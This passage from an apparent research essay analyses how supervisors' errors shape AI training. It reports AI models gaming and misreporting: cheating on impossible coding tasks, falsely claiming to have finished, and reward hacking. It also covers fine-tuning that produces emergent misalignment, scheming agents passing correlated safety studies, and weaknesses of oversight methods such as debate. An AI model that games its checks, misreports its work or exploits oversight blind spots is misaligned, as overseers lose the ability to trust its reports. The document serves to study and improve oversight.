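This looks like a threshold, below which the model treats bad answers as accidents. A short calculation shows how one could arise. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers two explanations of the training answers. Either they come from a helpful assistant that gets 5% of answers wrong by accident, or they come from a malicious one that gets 50% wrong on purpose. A wrong answer is ten times as likely if the assistant is malicious, and a correct one is 1.9 times as likely if it is helpful. If a share $s$ of answers is wrong, then $n$ answers multiply the odds of malice by

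$$\left(\frac{10^{\,s}}{1.9^{\,1-s}}\right)^{n}.$$

The bracket equals 1 when $s$ is about 22%. The switch is sharp with plenty of data. After 1,000 answers with 20% wrong, the odds move towards the helpful assistant by a factor of about $10^{23}$. With 25% wrong, they move towards the malicious one by a factor of about $10^{41}$. The threshold depends on what the learner expects from each kind of assistant.

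| Errors by a helpful assistant | Errors by a malicious assistant | Share of wrong answers at which malice becomes the better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 44% |
| 20% | 90% | 58% |

When honest mistakes are common, it takes more bad answers to suggest malice. Well-meaning programmers often write insecure code, which may be one reason it took a larger share of bad answers in code than in health advice to change the model's conduct elsewhere. Wang and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for the weaker effect of code, which is that they generated the code dataset differently.

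Dubiński and colleagues found that a clean test result below the threshold can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual test questions in two ways. In one, the coding format, they told the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text.

| Share of insecure code | Question format | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
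|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Ordinary | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even training data that is 90% insecure code seems harmless when the models are tested with ordinary questions. But when the questions used the coding format, the models were badly misaligned at 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5%. So the models had learned to behave badly in contexts that resembled the insecure code, rather than ignoring it as noise.

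The result makes sense because code requests had bad answers and conversations had good ones, so a model could learn to give bad answers only to code requests. In a second experiment, all the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip.

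The effect of bad examples also depends on which ones are present, not only on their share of the data. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and the worst ones differ between models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a trace of cheating in a model's early training examples was enough to make it cheat in later reinforcement learning, when it would otherwise have resisted. This effect is narrower than broad misalignment, but it is evidence against any single safe level of contamination. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict the effects of a dataset, and instructs it to consider how common the bad examples are and whether they look intentional or like random noise. This is a rule of thumb drawn from earlier research, but a reasonable one given the calculation above.

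### Permission to misbehave

If a model changes because of what bad answers imply about their author, explaining the same answers differently should change the result. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removed it when they tested the model. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

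When training the model on insecure code, they added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but broad misalignment almost disappeared. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it fell from roughly 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. A placebo instruction of similar length and wording, which mentioned writing code but no errors, didn't have this effect, so the instruction's meaning matters.

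The Bayesian calculation suggests why. A flawed answer was ten times as likely from a malicious assistant because a helpful one would seldom write it. If the instructions call for a flaw, both would write it, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the answer is not evidence of the assistant's character. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. They supported this by teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

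Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction suppresses a trait more if it elicits the trait more strongly before training. In some cases, the instruction pushed the trait below its original level.

The same thing happens with rewards. Jose and Stastny added an instruction saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model cheated, received the same rewards for it, and scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The checker's errors hadn't become rarer or less exploitable, so the result is hard to explain with a theory that describes errors only by how often they occur and on which inputs. The instruction doesn't fix the task itself, because the model still cheats on it.

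However, the effect of approving of cheating depends on how the approval is conveyed to the model. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, all higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. A model's stated view of cheating may therefore be a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change its other conduct.

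Inoculation can also hide the problem, as mixing does. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code looked fine on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues framed the question as material for a class. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on trivia questions with an instruction to give obviously false answers. When they later repeated that instruction with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false training answers. The rate was 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, which is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs.

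Results vary across models too. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication of the Anthropic work found no measurable benefit from inoculation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. The effect grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 once they included GPT-4o. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, larger students copied fewer errors. But size isn't the only factor. Among the eight open models compared in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the two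 newest were the least susceptible.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This supports the ordinary-learning reading, since early stopping is a standard remedy for label noise. However, the researchers found the right stopping point by testing conduct on unrelated questions throughout training, and they could not have found it from accuracy on the task.

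When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and stopping training early could not prevent this while preserving 90% of task performance. They think this is because bad medical advice is so close to the attitudes to harm and safety that the test measures. Some seemingly surprising changes in a model's character may therefore be the model doing slightly more of what it learned.

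Some researchers doubt that the effect is stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the quick recovery disappeared. Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's abilities, which can lower its conduct scores without changing its inclinations. All eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* became less coherent after fine-tuning, and two lost more than five percentage points of capability.

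A more basic objection is that training data can cause broad misalignment without being wrong. Tan and colleagues produced it with harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* (2026) repeated the test with odd aesthetic preferences and found that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with a reported 4% for insecure code. The effect may therefore have less to do with faulty feedback than with training a model to sound different from usual.

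Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is ordinary correlated generalisation. In pretraining text, people who give reckless advice also tend to say other objectionable things, so making a model more likely to do one also makes it more likely to do the other. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. We would expect this if fine-tuning brings out associations the model already had.

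I think this view is probably right, but it only partly supports the ordinary-learning reading, because an ordinary process can still cause harm where nobody is measuring it. Evidence that honest supervisors' mistakes don't have this effect would strengthen that reading, but we can learn little about such mistakes from the experiments, whose bad examples were mostly deliberate, consistent and common. Wang and colleagues did fine-tune models on ordinary human-written text, and found broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

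## Can better oversight remove systematic errors?

Extra votes and labels don't remove the errors that reviewers share, so better oversight has to help the supervisor see more or bring in information from elsewhere. If the reviewer who passes every patch with the database flaw misses it because he has only six minutes per patch, a longer review might solve the problem, but if he has never heard of such flaws, he could study the code all day and still miss it.

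### Paying for better judgments

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) considers the first kind of case more central. He expects the usual difficulty to be that a system takes too many actions for people to study each one closely, even though a person could eventually understand any one of them with enough work. The aim is then to get better judgments from each hour of human time, whereas people often picture scalable oversight as judging a system whose actions nobody could understand.

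Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of expert time, and a model submits 100,000 patches. That allows six minutes per patch, but finding the database flaw takes two hours, so every expert misses it every time. The company could instead spend 1,000 hours on two-hour reviews of 500 random patches, which leaves almost five and a half minutes for each of the others. If a fifth of the patches have the flaw, the long reviews will find about 100 examples, enough to reveal the pattern.

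This works only if a check the project has the budget for can reveal the truth. Shlegeris grants that an action could be so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole project, and then it wouldn't matter whether people could understand it in principle. He thinks this is unlikely for the first highly consequential AI systems, which he doesn't expect to be much smarter than people. A dangerous action by one of them might easily escape a routine check, but a check that used the project's whole budget would probably catch it.

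He also suggests that larger models may learn from fewer labels, so developers could buy a few very good ones. Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They priced a true label at one unit and a label from a small, weak model at a tenth of a unit. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model first on weak labels and then on true ones. The table shows the best results for each budget, averaged over three language tasks.

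| Budget (units) | Accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones, so about half the money goes to each kind. Weak labels are good value until the student has learned most of what it can from them. After that, true labels are worth their higher price.

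Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On a broad set of exam-style questions, even 1,024 true labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten labels, though Mallen and Belrose list possible reasons other than size, including its earlier training.

They also tried spending the money for true labels on the examples that the student was least sure about after training on weak labels. At a budget of 257, this gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error. This method could also miss a blind spot, because a student that has seen 200 patches with the database flaw, all marked safe, will be confident that the next one is safe and won't send it to an expert. A random sample would include some of these patches. The confidence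 loss that helped OpenAI's largest students did little here.

The true labels in these experiments came from the dataset's answer key, so paying more for a label always bought a correct one. The results show how to divide a budget when reliable labels exist, but not what to do when even the best available expert makes the same mistake as the reviewer.

### Debate

Debate is a way to use a judge's time more efficiently. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides who won. A reviewer who would never find the database flaw himself may understand it once a debater points to the line and shows what an attacker could type. Debate should help if judges can follow a good objection more easily than they can think of it themselves.

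Debate can also break a large question into small ones. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million facts. One debater divides her case into ten parts, and her opponent picks the part he thinks is wrong. She divides that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds, the judge has only one fact to check. The method assumes that the judge will get this fact right, whichever one it is. If there is a fact the judge would get wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it.

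Debate has helped people who started out with firm beliefs to judge claims more accurately. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Debate improved judges' accuracy by 4–10% more than consultancy did on claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, but sceptical judges who had begun with the wrong answer also improved, by 4.7%.

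It's less clear how well debate would work with a larger difference in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the results of four games between overseers and the systems they oversee. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. They measured differences in ability on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a 400-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. At that gap, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time with debate and 9.4–13.5% with the other games. The rates are lower for stronger systems.

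In a discussion of this work, Recchia and colleagues point out that the debates used questions of fixed difficulty. A more capable judge might therefore have done better by knowing more answers, without being any better at judging arguments.

### A budget for unknown mistakes

Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, is one of the researchers who first proposed debate. In 2025 he suggested a change to the rules that would protect a debate against a limited number of human mistakes, even when nobody knows where they are.

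He starts with an ideal procedure that would reach a safe conclusion by asking a person many questions. It is too expensive to run in full, and debate provides a way to skip most of the steps. The person is the procedure's only source of human judgment, so Irving calls her an oracle, $H$. If her mistakes are random, the procedure can repeat questions until they average out. If they are systematic, it has to find other questions that avoid them, which is a lot to ask of it. Irving therefore assumes a limit on how many questions she gets wrong. If $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

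$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. He has to keep within the same limit:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x)=1\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

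If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives changes to any $\varepsilon$-fraction of the answers.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Eight of the questions concern database commands, and the reviewer gets all eight wrong. Alice can't use those errors to defend an unsafe patch, because Bob can correct all eight. If the patch is safe and her case depends on a single answer, Bob can overwrite it and win unfairly. But if she has 21 questions and needs any 11 of the answers, he can't overwrite enough to stop her.

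The rule therefore replaces the problem of finding the reviewer's mistakes with that of finding arguments that don't depend on any small set of answers. This is progress if such arguments exist, but an analogy from the discussion of the proposal suggests that they often may not. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice then wins only if she could have proved her answer without the oracle.

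In practice, Bob can't write out his rule, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, the protocol asks Cliff whether to overwrite the answer, then resets him so that his earlier replies can't affect later ones. Anyone can test whether Cliff stays within the limit by drawing questions from $\mu$ and counting how many he marks for overwriting. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal of strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

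### Which questions count?

The limit $\varepsilon$ means little without specifying $\mu$, the questions it applies to. These could be the questions that people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters ask. The two could be very different, because debaters may learn to steer towards strange questions.

Suppose people normally receive a million equally likely questions, and trained debaters ask only 5,000 unusual ones among them. The reviewer is wrong about 3,000 of those 5,000 and right about everything else, so the error rate is 0.3% over all the questions and 60% over the ones debaters ask. With $\varepsilon$ still at 1%, neither way of measuring error gives a useful guarantee, because a 1% limit over all the questions would allow errors on all 5,000 that debaters ask, and the error rate on those 5,000 alone is far above 1%.

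| Questions used to measure $\varepsilon$ | Reviewer's error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those people normally receive | 0.3% | The assumption holds, but Bob can overwrite every answer the debate uses |
| Those the debaters ask | 60% | Bob can overwrite only 1% of the answers, but the assumption is false |

The reviewer looks excellent on normal questions, but the debaters' questions make up only 0.5% of the total, so Bob can mark all of them and no argument survives. Measuring $\varepsilon$ on the debaters' own questions gives him less room to interfere, but then people have to be reliable on questions chosen by systems that may have learned where people are unreliable. The debaters' behaviour at least shows which questions they ask, whereas perhaps nobody knows exactly what the normal distribution is.

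Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish $\varepsilon$ when there is no independent source of correct answers. Irving first replied that more resources, such as teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produce more accurate answers. If the distribution is also known, these answers give some information about $\varepsilon$. For example, if experts carefully check the reviewer's answers to 300 random questions and find no mistakes, developers can be about 95% confident that the reviewer is wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. This is Shlegeris's cost view again, and the estimate leaves out mistakes that the experts share with the reviewer.

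Irving's second reply, which he admitted "isn't amazing", is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system can no longer make progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This gives as much protection as possible while still letting the system make progress, but it doesn't show whether that is enough. For example, the system might stop making progress when $\varepsilon$ reaches 2%, even though people are wrong on 5% of the questions.

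### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers know what an evaluator mistakenly believed, they can sometimes still learn from his feedback. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed happened. His approval then shows that he values grasping, and the system can learn to grasp.

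They describe each course of events $\xi$ by a list of features $\lambda(\xi)$, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The evaluator gives each feature a value, and these values form a list $R$. The true value of what happened is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its value:

$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle.$$

The evaluator sees only an observation $o$, such as a video, and forms a belief $b(o)$ about the features. His feedback is

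$$G_O(o)=\langle b(o),R\rangle.$$

Suppose the two features are grasping the ball and damaging it. The evaluator gives 5 points to a video in which he believes the hand grasped the ball without damaging it, so grasping is worth 5. He gives 2 points to a video in which he believes the hand did both, so damage is worth −3. If the hand never touched the ball in the first video, that video's true value is 0, not 5.

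Feedback can leave some of an evaluator's values undetermined. The reviewer with the blind spot never believes that a patch has the database flaw, so developers can't learn how much he would mind it from his verdicts, however many they collect. To find out, they would have to get him to recognise the flaw in some examples, perhaps by demonstrating the attack, and see how he rates those. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover the possible combinations of features.

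The method assumes that the developers know the relevant features, when each one is present, and what the evaluator believes about it. It also assumes that values are additive and that the evaluator's scores follow exactly from them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that separating people's wishes from their mistakes requires extra assumptions of this kind. They are demanding here because a company that can already tell which patches have the flaw may not need the reviewer to find it. The method helps more when it is hard to tell what people want than when it is hard to tell what happened.

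Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the features people use. They have not tested this preliminary proposal in an experiment.

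A simpler version has had some testing. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, changes the standard formula for learning from comparisons to account for how closely a rater's choices are likely to match his real preferences. If a rater can't check the facts, his preference for a fluent answer is only weak evidence that he cares little about accuracy. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave factual accuracy more weight than models trained by existing methods did.

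### Leaving out the labels

Unsupervised elicitation avoids the supervisor's mistakes by not using his labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that a pretrained model already understands concepts such as truth and mathematical correctness, and look for labels that fit together according to the model. They score a set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labels})-I(D).$$

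The first part is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its question $x_i$ and the rest of the labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

The example has four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. The other two are the reverse of these. Logically, exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true. What the model has already learned about harm makes it easier to predict that honesty and correct code are both the harmless options.

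Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. If the score rises, the search keeps the change. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on. It accepts a fall of 5 about 61% of the time when $T$ is 10, but less than 1% of the time when $T$ is 1. The search can revisit earlier examples, so bad starting labels usually have a limited effect on the result.

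The next table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Answer key or people | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% (answer key) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% (answer key) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (people) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
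| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (answer key) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the last task, so the model recovered an ability that their labels would have taught it badly. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model for a stronger Claude model assigned these scores, so they might not reveal an error that all the models share.

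The method fails when the right concept isn't already salient to the model, because a model can't discover an arbitrary preference by being consistent. In one test, the right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

It's harder to tell which idea the model would choose if two were consistent. A human simulator's answers are also consistent, because people's mistakes follow patterns. The result on common misconceptions is encouraging, since what people say about these topics often differs from what is true. But the questions and answers had been public for years, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama had seen them in pretraining. For harder tasks, the method relies on honest, helpful conduct being the most natural way to extend good examples from easy tasks, and on the search finding it.

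The model's own labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. This seems surprising because random errors did less harm in the earlier experiments. This comparison put labelled examples in the prompt instead of training on them, so the model may have had too few for random mistakes to average out. The model may also have been likely to make its own mistakes anyway, in which case including them in the prompt did little extra harm.

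*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory covering both this method and debate. It treats coherence as a way to choose among explanations of limited data, and proves that self-improvement works when the pretrained model's expectations are close to the process that produced the data. If those expectations contain a systematic error, searching longer for coherence may only make the labels agree with that error. Wen and colleagues still want people to check that the model has understood a principle as intended.

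### When checking raises confidence in a wrong answer

The cost view assumes that extra effort brings people closer to the truth. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people know an AI system's answer before they start checking. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

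For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

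| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |

So participants did about as well as someone who accepted every answer without looking anything up. Each participant spent roughly 16 hours researching the 48 questions. Their average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during this research even when the answer was wrong.

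To see why that is a mistake, suppose a claim in a right answer checks out 95% of the time, and a claim in a wrong answer checks out 80% of the time. If a participant is 75% confident that an answer is right and confirms one claim, her confidence should rise to only 78%. If the claim turns out to be false, her confidence should drop to 43%. Over many wrong answers, her average confidence should fall from 75% to about 71%. It will rise if she treats every confirmed claim as strong support and forgets that wrong answers also contain true claims.

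Participants' explanations fit this account. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the correct answer.

The research was of some use, since participants' odds moved towards GPT-4's answer by about twice the factor when it was right as when it was wrong. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues also report that ten people who worked without any AI help averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm, but the top two scores do show that some non-experts could usually find the right answer in the time available.

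In an earlier experiment with 192 people, participants chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. They scored 69% if they only chatted with it and 73% if they first read its arguments for both answers. The arguments helped mainly when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. This result was exploratory, but it fits the idea behind debate and the findings of Rahman et al.

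The same researchers reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't, so the advantage should shrink as models improve.

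They say we can learn little about oversight in general from their results, because they tested simple methods and judges without expertise. GPT-4 is also an old model now. But they knew of no public test in which people judging a frontier model did better with an oversight method than by just reading the model's preferred answer.

Using AI judges wouldn't automatically avoid the problem. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found confirmation bias in language models that were trying to discover hidden rules. Instructions based on methods for helping people counter this bias raised the models' success rate from 42% to 56% on average, and further training made some of the improvement carry over to a new task. So developers can reduce this systematic error once they have identified it, at least where they know the right answers.

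### Ten papers with one assumption

Oversight can also fail even when every individual judgment is sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, considers a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. People would combine the results to estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. But the studies may all be wrong for the same reason.

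Suppose ten studies each clear the new agent. Each study always clears a safe agent and clears a scheming one 30% of the time. Before seeing the results, the developers put the chance of scheming at 50%. If the studies fail independently, the chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is about six in a million, so the developers can be almost certain that the agent is safe.

Now suppose the studies share an assumption about how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. A scheming agent passes every study if the assumption is false, and passes each one independently 22% of the time if it is true. Each study still wrongly clears a scheming agent 30% of the time overall, but the probability of scheming after ten good results is now 9%, about 15,000 times as high as before. A hundred more studies of the same kind would leave it at 9%, so lowering it requires testing the assumption.

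Systematic errors may be harder to remove when AI agents do the research than when humans do. Agents can share training data, internal settings and the biases of one reward model, and they can produce more studies than people have time to compare. Their mistakes may also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

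Breaking the problem into smaller questions helps if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole. But one piece might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent, and experts could disagree about that too. Debate usually represents a claim as a chain of logical steps, so it doesn't provide a way to combine ten uncertain results whose errors may be correlated. Even if no two studies seem related, a larger group of them can be.

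In many sciences, experiments eventually expose shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that alignment researchers can't rely on the same process, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

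This argument is about future research, and evidence from current systems supports only part of it. The paper cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard. But the companies caught these cases, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to find.

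One proposed remedy is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people could check carefully. Another agent would test how well the new studies predict the conclusions of the old ones. This would leave less evidence to combine, but the test rewards agreement with the original research. If a hundred papers rely on the same false assumption, new studies that share it will score well.

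## What evidence would tell the two readings apart?

The two readings differ on whether the usual remedies are enough and whether the remaining errors get worse as models improve, so an experiment has to test those questions to tell the readings apart. Finding that a student copies a reviewer's blind spot does not favor the alignment-specific reading, because noisy-label theory also predicts it. A student that outperforms its supervisor may have removed only the random errors, so that result does not establish the ordinary-learning reading.

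### Five tests

The table turns the disagreement into five tests. The last column lists results that wouldn't settle anything, because both readings allow them.

| Test | Ordinary-learning reading predicts | Alignment-specific reading predicts | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change which labels are wrong, but not how many | Error rates for each kind of input predict the damage, whoever the supervisor is | Students copy errors sooner if pretraining taught them about supervisors of that kind | Systematic errors do more harm than random ones |
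| Add labels from independent judges | A modest number of better labels removes the copied errors | Errors persist wherever the extra judges don't look | Votes from reviewers with the same blind spot don't help |
| Strengthen the student but not the supervisor | Wrong labels cause fewer errors in stronger students | Wrong labels cause more errors once the student can predict its supervisor | Overall accuracy rises |
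| Optimise harder against the reward | Fresh audits and retraining maintain true quality | True quality falls while audits still look good | Reward and quality diverge if nobody updates the checker |
| Check conduct outside the task | Honest mistakes harm only the task and similar ones | Honest mistakes change conduct in unrelated situations | Deliberately bad examples change conduct elsewhere |

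When Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed, students removed random errors but learned simple patterns of error. The study didn't vary how much the students knew about the supervisor. A sharper test would compare mistakes that people make with equally common mistakes that follow an invented rule. Researchers could first check that a network without pretraining learns both patterns equally fast. If a pretrained model then copies the human mistakes after a few hundred labels but needs tens of thousands to learn the invented ones, its knowledge of people must be helping it learn the human mistakes faster.

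The source of the extra labels matters as much as their number. Suppose a security team tests patches to the payment system and adds its verdicts to the training data. The student might learn to catch the database flaw everywhere, or only in payment patches. Alignment researcher Jan Leike raises a similar concern in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He calls relying on a model's answers to questions that nobody can check a "leap of faith on generalization", and expects superhuman models to understand when developers are taking it. To test whether the student catches the flaw only in payment patches, researchers could keep correct answers for both payment patches and other patches, but train only on those for payment patches.

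The test with stronger students is easy to misread. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but they would also have made fewer of those mistakes if trained on perfect labels. To separate the two effects, researchers could train each student twice, once on the supervisor's labels and once on true ones, and compare its errors on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

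| Of the supervisor's 400 errors | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated after training on the supervisor's labels | 300 | 200 |
| Repeated after training on true labels | 240 | 60 |
| Difference due to the supervisor's labels | 60 | 140 |

The large student repeats fewer errors than the small one, but the supervisor's labels harm it more than twice as much. Only the last row bears on the dispute, and to calculate it, researchers must also train students of each size on true labels.

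Researchers could test stronger optimisation by training one group of policies against a fixed reward model and another against a reward model they retrain every 100 steps on new human verdicts. If retraining keeps true quality from falling, the problem is mostly that the fixed reward model is out of date. If quality falls anyway, the people giving the new verdicts must be missing whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Leike wrote that his team hadn't yet studied how well a reward model trained on weak labels withstands optimisation.

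To test behavior outside the task, researchers could train one copy of a model on reviewers' real verdicts and another on corrected versions of them. Honest mistakes may have small effects, so researchers would need about 4,700 independent answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.5% to 1% at the 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs, because a single run can be misleading.

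### Who marks the answers?

All of these tests need a judge who is better than the training signal. If researchers grade students against the reviewer's verdicts, every copied error counts as a success. Wei Dai's objection about measuring people's error rates applies here too.

A somewhat better judge can still get the trend wrong. Suppose a small student copies 100 of the reviewer's errors, and an expert recognises 60 of them. A larger student copies 200, but these are subtler, and the expert recognises only 50. In both cases she catches errors that the reviewer missed, but her count falls while the true number doubles. The comparison works only if she catches about the same share of errors each time, or if the researchers know how that share changes.

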